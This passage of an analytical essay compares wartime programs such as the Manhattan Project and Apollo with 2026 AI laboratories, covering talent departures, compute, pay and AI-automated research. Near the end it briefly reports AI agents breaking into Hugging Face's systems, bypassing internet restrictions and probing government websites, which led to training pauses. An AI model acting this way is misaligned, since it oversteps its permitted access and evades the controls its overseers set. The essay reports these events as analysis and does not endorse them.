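*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) summarises related work by Waldinger that traces the lasting damage to weaker hiring. Losing their dismissed colleagues did not make the scientists who stayed less productive. If that holds more widely, a core group is valuable partly because of the people it attracts, and the harm from losing it may take years to appear.

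Moser and colleagues studied what the United States gained from the same dismissals. They identified 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, of whom the Nazis dismissed 93, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. The economists counted patents by American inventors from 1920 to 1970, excluding the émigrés' own, and compared 60 technical fields where an émigré had patented with 106 where only other German chemists had. After 1933, American patenting rose about 31 percent more in the émigrés' fields.

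The émigrés might have moved into fields that were already about to grow. To allow for this, the economists repeated the comparison using the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when the chemists had no reason to consider American prospects. This gave an increase of 71 percent. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, particularly because the estimates fell when the economists accounted for each field's earlier trend.

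Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to the fields, and it peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s, around two decades after the dismissals. A four-year weapons program would have ended long before most of this benefit arrived. The results also leave out émigré physicists such as Szilard and Teller, whose work was often secret and seldom led to patents.

New experts do not always help the people already in a field. Moser and colleagues cite research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, which found that after Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, American mathematicians in the same fields published less, possibly because the two groups were competing for a fixed amount of journal space and other resources. Gröttrup and Korolev would have competed similarly for test stands.

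Studies of scientists' deaths come closer to the removal test. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. They matched the scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover, though the decline became clear only after three or four years. The decline was about 12 percent for co-authors who worked on the most similar problems, but no greater for those at the same institution.

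A permanent loss of this size is serious, but it doesn't come close to halting a field. The economists also found little sign that the co-authors suffered from losing a route to grants or useful contacts, and they think the main loss was of ideas. Korolev's death was different because the N-1 already had a design, and the program mainly lost his ability to get other people to support it.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin extended the question to whole subfields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using the deaths of 452 scientists. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about 21 percent fewer articles in the subfield, while other researchers published about 9 percent more. Within five years, the increase had offset the decline. Most of the new work came from outsiders who had written little or nothing in the subfield before, and an unusually large share of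 it became highly cited.

Few of the dead scientists had recently sat on grant panels or edited journals, so the economists think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure rather than formally shut out. Progress on the centrifuge also had to wait for outsiders after Beams failed, but in his case officials had funded nobody else.

Both studies of deaths include a caveat that applies to nearly every case in the table. According to the earlier one, collaboration may work differently where research depends on expensive equipment, and the later one includes a warning against applying its results to "big science". A subfield of biology can recover by turning to new questions, but a government that wants a Moon rocket still needs the rocket, and newcomers with fresh ideas may not be able to get money to build another one.

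### Biases in the record

Historians write more about programs that succeeded than about those that failed. All five countries in the hydrogen bomb comparison eventually tested one. The comparison leaves out any country that looked for the idea and gave up, so the intervals show how long success took but not how likely it was. The German uranium project and the N-1 are well-documented failures, but people study them in large part because rival programs succeeded.

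Participants such as Khariton, Billaud and Chertok also supplied much of the evidence, and each had his own reputation or his colleagues' to defend. Their interests differed, so their accounts cannot all be biased in the same direction, but nearly all come from scientists, engineers and managers. The prisoners who built the Soviet plants could rarely publish their own accounts.

Secrecy also led to physics getting more attention than engineering, because governments could release information about physics more safely. In 2013 a reader told Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, that he could not remember seeing a photograph of the inside of K-25, the Manhattan Project's most expensive plant. Wellerstein realised that he could not either, though an archive soon produced a few. He thinks storytelling also contributed, since physicists racing to solve a puzzle are more fun to read about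 than the construction of very large buildings.

Correcting this bias can lead to exaggeration in the other direction. According to Wellerstein, Reed checked the records and found that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of all the electricity generated in the United States, not the popular figure of one seventh.

Another weakness of the delay estimates is that each depends on a judgement about the bottleneck. The estimated delay from losing the implosion group is as short as three weeks only because Oak Ridge had almost finished the uranium for a different bomb. If that uranium had been ready six months later, losing the group would have delayed the first explosion by nearly seven months.

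The delays also cannot be added together, because each estimate is based on losing only one person or group and having capable colleagues take over the work. Los Alamos could perhaps have replaced any one of Kistiakowsky, Bacher, and von Neumann with a delay of some months to the implosion bomb. Losing all three at once would have left far fewer people to replace them, and the delay could have been much longer than the three separate delays combined.

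## How far AI laboratories resemble these programs

Nobody knows yet how the AI programs will turn out, so it is too early to estimate delays like those at Hanford or in the N-1 program. The four tests still apply in part. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies produced much evidence for applying them by losing famous researchers, hiring one another's staff and, in Anthropic's case, publishing accounts.

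### Spending beside the Manhattan Project and Apollo

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP. NASA spent about 0.8 percent at the height of Apollo. Berg and Ho (2025) convert these shares into today's dollars in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest far more than either amount in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results.

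| Program | Spending in one year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion, scaled to today's economy | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion, scaled to today's economy | 0.8% |
| Four companies' plans for 2026 | About $725 billion | About 2.4% |

The last percentage uses the GDP implied by the other rows, $30.5 trillion ($122 billion divided by 0.004). It overstates AI spending because the four companies build worldwide and their plans include ordinary cloud servers and Amazon's warehouses. But even if only a third of the money went to AI in the United States, it would roughly equal Apollo's peak.

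Researchers account for a small share of the companies' spending. Even if each of the roughly 50 people in Meta's central team cost $100 million a year, which is surely too high for an average, the team would cost $5 billion. That is less than 3 percent of the $181 billion that the four companies planned to invest on average. Los Alamos took 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's money, but that covered the whole laboratory, including its equipment.

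Anthropic's accounts provide a firmer figure, implying that compute and infrastructure made up just over half of its costs in the first half of 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the company spent $8.95 billion on them. Its revenue of $16.3 billion and operating loss of $693 million imply total costs of about $17 billion. Some of that compute served customers rather than research. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that the company has committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing.

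Berg and Ho also estimated that if the United States government spent as freely as it did on Apollo, the country could train a model using about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations (single additions and multiplications performed by a chip). They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. A dollar bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and they expected that to improve by 30 percent a year. They also assumed that all the chips would run for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, in a less precise number format that doubles the speed.

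A second method, based on the sales of the chip company Nvidia, gave 3 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 is between the two estimates, and is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They think a national project could bring training on this scale forward by about two years.

The calculation covers chips and electricity but not the time people need. Engineers test a design in smaller runs before a very large one, and Berg and Ho concede that this work happens in sequence and is hard to speed up. The four companies now plan to spend three times as much per year as the imagined government, but their spending is split among rival firms and many uses. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's AI chips in one organisation would alone bring training forward by about a year.

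### Is compute the counterpart of fissile material?

Compute resembles fissile material in that it comes from huge, expensive plants, and a program with too little of it cannot reach the frontier on ideas alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch doubts that better methods can make up for a tenfold shortage.

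Figures on talent support the view that compute matters more than the number of good researchers. Among the NeurIPS authors in the Carnegie Endowment study, the share working in China rose from 27 to 41 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent. If the number of good researchers set the pace, Chinese laboratories should have been catching up. Epoch's tentative view is that the gap in capabilities hardly changed, because the gap in compute hardly changed. However, the NeurIPS figures cannot rule out that the pace depends on the few hundred people able to train a leading model.

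In other ways compute is unlike fissile material. A country with less than a minimum quantity of fissile material cannot build a bomb, whereas a laboratory with too little compute can still train a weaker model. In both cases, better methods can reduce the amount required. Von Neumann pointed out that implosion could save fissile material, and Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's earlier o1.

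The most important difference is that AI researchers need compute for their own work. Los Alamos could finish the rest of the uranium bomb before the uranium arrived, but an AI researcher often cannot tell whether an idea works on a large scale without a large experiment. According to Epoch, laboratories use most of their compute for experiments. They therefore need compute both to test ideas and to produce models. Researchers without enough of it have a problem similar to that of Korolev's engineers, who designed a first stage that they could never fire on the ground.

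It is hard to call either experts or compute the bottleneck in AI, because more compute lets researchers test ideas sooner and better researchers waste less compute. A shortage of one therefore slows the other, whereas the design and the factory in the invented example could proceed separately.

### Google after Shazeer and Jumper

The most prominent removal test in AI is at Google. On 16 June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of three leaders of its Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. Google had brought him back less than two years earlier through a $2.7 billion deal with his startup. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that John Jumper said within the same week that he was going to Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel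 Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Google's shares fell by as much as 7 percent the following Monday, 22 June, according to Semafor. Outlook Business' *Alphabet Loses $270 Bn After Google AI Departures* reports a fall of nearly 5 percent, which may be the closing figure. It dates the fall to 19 June, but American stock exchanges were closed that day for a public holiday.

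Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, replied that it had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench of any of the labs". A spokesperson said that so few departures would not affect Google's overall course. The share price is weak evidence against these claims because it reflects investors' fears rather than the actual damage to Gemini. Investors were also reacting to a suggestion by Microsoft's chief executive that AI was becoming a commodity.

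More people left in August. The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup* reported that Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, the other two leaders of Gemini, were founding a startup called Discovery Loop with two well-known colleagues. Hassabis gave up daily management of the laboratory at the same time. Google had still not released the flagship model planned for June.

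On 30 September Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 53 on an index of test results, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and up from 30 for Google's previous model in the same class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which published the scores, placed Google among the top three laboratories again, although only selected users could try the model.

Argon does not show that the departures were harmless. Hassabis had already praised the unreleased Gemini 4 in his August memo, so its former leaders had probably made many of the decisions behind it before they left. Like the designer in the invented example, they may have left after finishing their work. The flagship's delay is equally poor evidence that the departures did harm, because Google missed its June date in the month Shazeer left, too soon for his absence to explain much of the delay.

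The only measurements so far are share prices and test scores, which also reflect other changes at Google. The first Gemini model planned without its three former leaders will be a better test, but even that may come too early, because in the studies of scientists' deaths the loss to their co-authors became clear only after three or four years.

### Startups founded by departing researchers

Many researchers move to a laboratory that already has plenty of compute. Of the people who left Google DeepMind over the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zecki in IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 核心高管再出走，首席战略官跳槽 Anthropic*. These moves are a poor test of whether capability moves with researchers, because the new employers were already strong. Startups are a better test, because their researchers start without compute and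 have to find it.

Investors call the new research startups "neolabs". Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 founded in two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 percent, or at most ten, had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published any code, and that was often a research demonstration. The totals depend on what counts as a neolab. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab*, an investor's account, gives more than 40 that raised $40 billion over three years.

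Investors often fund AI laboratories long before they have a product. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million, more than $21 million per employee, with fewer than 30 employees and nothing released, according to The Next Web (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has a product, a platform for adapting AI models. But it lost one of its founders to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026 (Low, 2026).

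The lack of products is not yet a sign of failure. Most of these firms are very young, and some have put off selling anything to concentrate on research. Fairchild's founders had a transistor within a year, but they were improving an existing device.

A team can leave a leading laboratory and build another, as former OpenAI executives did when they founded Anthropic. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) described Anthropic as far more developed than the newer startups. But Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in six years, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion in total, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

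Know-how seems to transfer with people, as it did from Shockley to Fairchild, but a new AI laboratory needs far more capital than Fairchild did to use that know-how at the frontier. Discovery Loop, founded by former Google employees, has partly met this need by taking investment from Google and renting computing capacity from its cloud division.

### How soon rivals catch up

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by about four months. In its April essay, it described the lag as roughly constant, although the gap in training compute had grown. This lag is far shorter than the roughly three years between the American and Soviet ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which suggests that no laboratory's researchers are irreplaceable for long.

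But the followers are not working independently, because researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct methods from what rivals have published. Epoch also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put effort into something because another has shown it can be done. Every country that developed the hydrogen bomb after the United States likewise knew that it could be built.

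Other groups can reproduce AI advances quickly. A small academic team, working from limited public information, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months.

A laboratory can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, a method often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. It estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI laboratories. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. A follower that uses distillation depends on the leader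 having finished first, much as Khariton's team depended on Los Alamos.

After learning the leader's method, a follower must also train a model with it, which Epoch supposes takes about three months. If so, a four-month lag leaves about a month to work out what the leader did, unless the follower was already trying something similar.

The lag therefore shows how soon others can follow, but not how long they would have taken alone. Epoch credits OpenAI and Google, which both have abundant compute, with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (rules for how performance improves with more compute and data) and reasoning models. Compute may explain these advances, but the two companies could also afford better people. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Because money, talent and compute are concentrated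 in the same few companies, their inventions cannot show which mattered most.

### What very high pay shows

Oppenheimer earned about $10,000 a year at Los Alamos, or a little under $200,000 in today's money. Meta reportedly offered OpenAI's top researchers packages of $100 million, and Low mentions offers of more than $300 million elsewhere in the industry. A $100 million package is about 500 times Oppenheimer's yearly salary, adjusted for inflation, though some of these offers may cover several years.

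Oppenheimer took a government job in wartime, and no rival laboratory was bidding for him. His salary is therefore no guide to what the project would have lost without him, or to what a company would have paid him, so the pay gap doesn't confirm what Aschenbrenner and Zuckerberg believe about small groups.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) argues that even today's pay gaps can arise from small differences in ability, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. The effect requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that an employer cannot replace quality with quantity. AI meets the first condition because nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, so a small improvement reaches all of them. It meets the second because a laboratory has enough compute for only a limited number of experiments.

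Epoch illustrates this with a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers adds little, because they share the same ten experiments and end up with the same two insights.

Suppose each experiment costs $100 million. If the superstar needs 10 experiments to get three insights and a very good researcher needs 15, matching the superstar would cost another $500 million. The laboratory could sensibly pay the superstar hundreds of millions more for being one and a half times as productive. If experiments were cheap, it would run five more instead. On this account, very high pay is partly a result of scarce compute.

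The example depends on very good researchers having the same two insights. If instead they all studied the same ten results, and each had an independent one-in-five chance of learning something from any given result, two of them would between them learn from 3.6 results on average, more than the superstar's three. Epoch's example is more convincing if the superstar's skill lies in choosing which experiments to run, because adding a second researcher does not make room for an eleventh experiment.

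Epoch acknowledges that it knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality, so nobody can yet say how much of the pay gap the superstar effect explains. Companies in a race may also pay more than a researcher is worth to anyone else, or misjudge how much quality matters. Some highly paid researchers manage teams as well. Others know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. Hiring one of them saves a company the cost of those experiments, which could justify a very large offer even if the newcomer is no better a scientist than its existing staff.

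## How commercial AI laboratories differ from wartime state programs

AI companies work under very different conditions from the wartime programs, yet officials and executives compare their work to the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and that in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 proposing a Manhattan Project for AI with about 50 top people, according to 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026).

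### Several firms instead of one state

In the Manhattan Project, one government set the goal, paid for the work and decided who got scarce materials. Wall Street Journal columnist Peggy Noonan considers this the crucial difference. In *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (Mint, October 2026), she writes that the government "initiated and oversaw the entire enterprise", whereas private companies started and funded the work on AI.

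The U.S. government ran the atomic bomb project, but physicists such as Szilard and Oliphant had to push it to do so. Lyman Briggs could hold up British findings that a bomb was feasible because his Uranium Committee was the official channel for uranium work. An AI researcher whose company rejects an idea can take it to another company or to investors, so a few people can start something new more easily. But any one group has less effect on the pace of the field, because its rivals carry on without it.

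Rival AI laboratories are close in performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI, in fourth place, had 1,481. Under the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53 percent of the time. The gap may be wider on difficult research tasks, which few Arena users are likely to try.

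The historian Adam Tooze thinks that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project overlooks the role of money. In the Financial Times in October 2026, he argued that "political economy" separates AI from the bomb. He described the main actors in AI as businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. If he is right, researchers have less control over the pace of AI development than their fame suggests, because investors expect the work to continue.

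Gibbons worries about an even smaller group, the company heads. She compares them to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, because they can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the power to release a model is different from the ability to get it built sooner.

Noonan objects that Altman, unlike Oppenheimer, is not a scientist. But she credits him with a talent for judging technical people and knowing where to find money. Those talents make him more like Groves, who was probably harder to replace than Oppenheimer.

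### No agreed finish

After the test in July 1945, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) contrasts this with AGI, which researchers do not agree on how to recognise. The disagreement continues. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-6 Astra and welcomed his audience to the age of AGI, according to La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*. OpenAI said the model had all but completed the ARC Prize Foundation's test, but the foundation stated in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

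Commercial AI laboratories have no agreed endpoint, so their apparent pace depends on the measure used. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text after the first, general stage of its training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 was little better by this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Yet GPT-5.2 could do far more, because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training, which this measure does not cover.

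AI companies also earn money from each release, while an unfinished bomb was useless. If a good idea arrives three months late, a company can keep selling its existing model and use the idea in the next one, though it may lose customers to a faster rival. Researchers can therefore be very important to their employer while making little difference to the field.

### Researchers who can leave

Martin and Halina point out that the war let the United States gather nearly all the relevant experts to work on one goal under strict secrecy. Groves also tried to limit what most of them knew to what their jobs required. AI researchers can change employers, and they remember which experiments worked. A company that hires one can ask them questions for years, whereas the Soviet Union got only reports from Fuchs while he was at Los Alamos.

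AI companies try to control what their staff reveal. In 2024, current and former employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, but it also describes permissive rules that let top researchers boast about their work and criticise rivals online. OpenAI also published its perplexity figures, while acknowledging that they would help competitors see where it stood.

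Researchers at commercial AI laboratories can change employers, which gives each of them more power over the employer but also spreads a group's knowledge, so the field depends less on any one group. Secrecy had the opposite effect in the Soviet bomb program, where so few scientists saw the stolen American documents that a newcomer could not easily have replaced one of them.

### A model is a file

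The Soviet program had a description of the American bomb in 1945 but still had to make its own plutonium. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of numbers on a disk, and La Nación notes that anyone with access can copy it in minutes. A thief would get the finished product as well as the plans, but would still need chips to run the model and would not necessarily know how to train the next one.

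Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, so often nobody has to steal anything. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model led the best downloadable one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024, so copying has not removed the leaders' advantage. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation".

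La Nación, citing an American government estimate, says the best Chinese models are nine months behind the leaders, and contrasts this with the four years the Soviet Union took to match the first American atomic test. Copying explains only part of the difference, because Chinese laboratories also do their own research and already have many of the chips they need.

Copying lets followers manage with fewer experts of their own, but it does not help anyone reach a result first. It also means that one careless or disloyal employee could give away more than Fuchs did.

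### AI that does AI research

An AI model can help develop its successor, which an atomic bomb could not do. Engineers have long used computers to design chips, but AI companies now have their models do much of the research themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

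"Leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but people were involved in every area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

These figures depend on Claude's judgement of its own work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Anthropic acknowledges that having AI assess AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D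 work*.

The share of work that AI does is also different from the time it saves. If the 26 percent of tasks that Claude led had taken 26 percent of the time, and Claude had then done them instantly, the work overall would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. The slowest remaining step limits the gain, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project needs 60 hours to write code and 40 to check it. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 46 hours instead of 100. Even if AI wrote it instantly, the checking would still take 40 hours. Anthropic has this problem because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

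Outside evaluators have found a larger effect than the 26 percent figure alone would suggest. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5.

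METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders cannot check whether the work was limited mainly by people or by compute.

Automation could make a core group more or less important, depending on how far it goes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic sees itself on a path where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more while humans keep choosing the direction. Those 100 people would have far more influence than any group at Los Alamos. But if AI could also choose the direction, the company could lose most of them without slowing down.

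Automation may also make researchers less valuable when they move. AI companies use internal models more powerful than the ones they sell, and a researcher who leaves to found a startup loses access to them. Fairchild's founders, by contrast, could buy much of the equipment they had used at Shockley's laboratory.

### Who could stop the work in 1945 and in 2026?

Scientists who objected to the use of the atomic bomb had no way to prevent it. Martin and Halina consider this the one real resemblance between AI and the Manhattan Project, because the people who build a technology often have little say in how others use it. They cite the Franck Report, in which Chicago physicists warned that using the bomb in war would lead to an arms race.

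On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

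According to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the tools in the letter were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. La Nación compares it with Szilard's petition and calls it corporate marketing. That seems too harsh, because the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which employees taking part in a publicity campaign would have had little reason to do.

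OpenAI did stop some of its work that summer, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a stage in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

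In September, OpenAI began a broader pause, which covered training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributed the pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents that had probed American government websites.

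| Action | Who took it | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Rotblat's departure, December 1944 | One physicist | None |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Physicists in Chicago | None |
| Szilard's petition, July 1945 | 70 signatories | None; Truman never saw it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 signatories on the first day | No known effect on pace; two companies endorsed it |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | The company's management | Some training stopped |

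The managers of an AI company can stop its training, whereas no scientist in 1945 could stop work on the bomb. But they cannot stop their competitors. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon only days after news of OpenAI's second pause. When asked in an interview that Noonan quotes whether he would press a button that paused every company, Altman replied that "we'll need things like antitrust exemptions" before such talks could begin. Noonan treats this as a lawyer's evasion, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, whereas Groves needed no exemption to change his own schedule.

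Researchers below the top level have influence mainly because they can leave. Curi reports that Brockman scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers criticised the group. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with states on regulation, though a spokesperson said the company based its policy on what it saw in its technology. At Anthropic, researchers complicated negotiations with the Pentagon. When Jacob Coxon resigned and attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who stayed supported him in public.

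These examples are about politics and contracts, and none shows that researchers slowed the technology. A researcher who quits in protest and joins a rival may just move the work there. Nobody has tried a walkout across several companies, which would be much harder for the companies to withstand.

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, doubts that the people trying to build superintelligent AI will stop, and thinks it will very probably be built if it is possible. He says their reasons for continuing sound "eerily similar" to those of the atomic scientists. The Manhattan Project gives his view some support. Fear of a German bomb persuaded many scientists to join, but most stayed after that danger had passed.

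### Are the laboratories moving closer to the state?

Several of these differences would shrink if the US government took control of AI. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House has linked to the Manhattan Project. The program brings 17 national laboratories together with companies and universities, mainly to speed up scientific research with AI rather than to build the most advanced models. According to CoinGeek, its budget is $1 billion, half of it from Japan. The four largest technology companies planned to invest more than 700 times as much in 2026.

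In 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies would voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine new models before release. An earlier proposal allowed 90 days.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

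These measures give the government more information but not the power Groves had over money, materials and staff. The accord could affect the pace if companies build on it. Altman has cited it as a basis for discussing perplexity, and he hopes the field can agree on common limits. Under a binding limit, a better researcher might help a company reach the permitted level sooner but could not take it past that level.

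Closer ties with the government would not necessarily weaken the core groups. Roosevelt did not need the approval of the physicists at Los Alamos, but Curi reports that any agreement the companies make with the administration also has to satisfy their leading scientists.

### Are early semiconductors a closer precedent?

Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. Private companies built it piece by piece, people disagreed about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Their 2019 claim that no AI program came close to the Manhattan Project's funding is no longer true.

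The early semiconductor industry is a better precedent than wartime programs for the effect of small groups in commercial AI. Chip companies competed for customers, earned money from each new product and had no final goal. Engineers who changed employers or founded new firms spread knowledge that helped the industry grow. Fairchild declined after its leaders left, but the industry kept growing. If AI follows this pattern, losing its best researchers could ruin a laboratory without slowing the field.

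The comparison with early chipmakers is weaker in other respects. Early chips could not be copied like a file or do the research for their successors, and their makers had no reason to ask the government for a way to slow development. Starting a competitor was also much cheaper than it is in AI, where far fewer groups of departing employees can become serious rivals.
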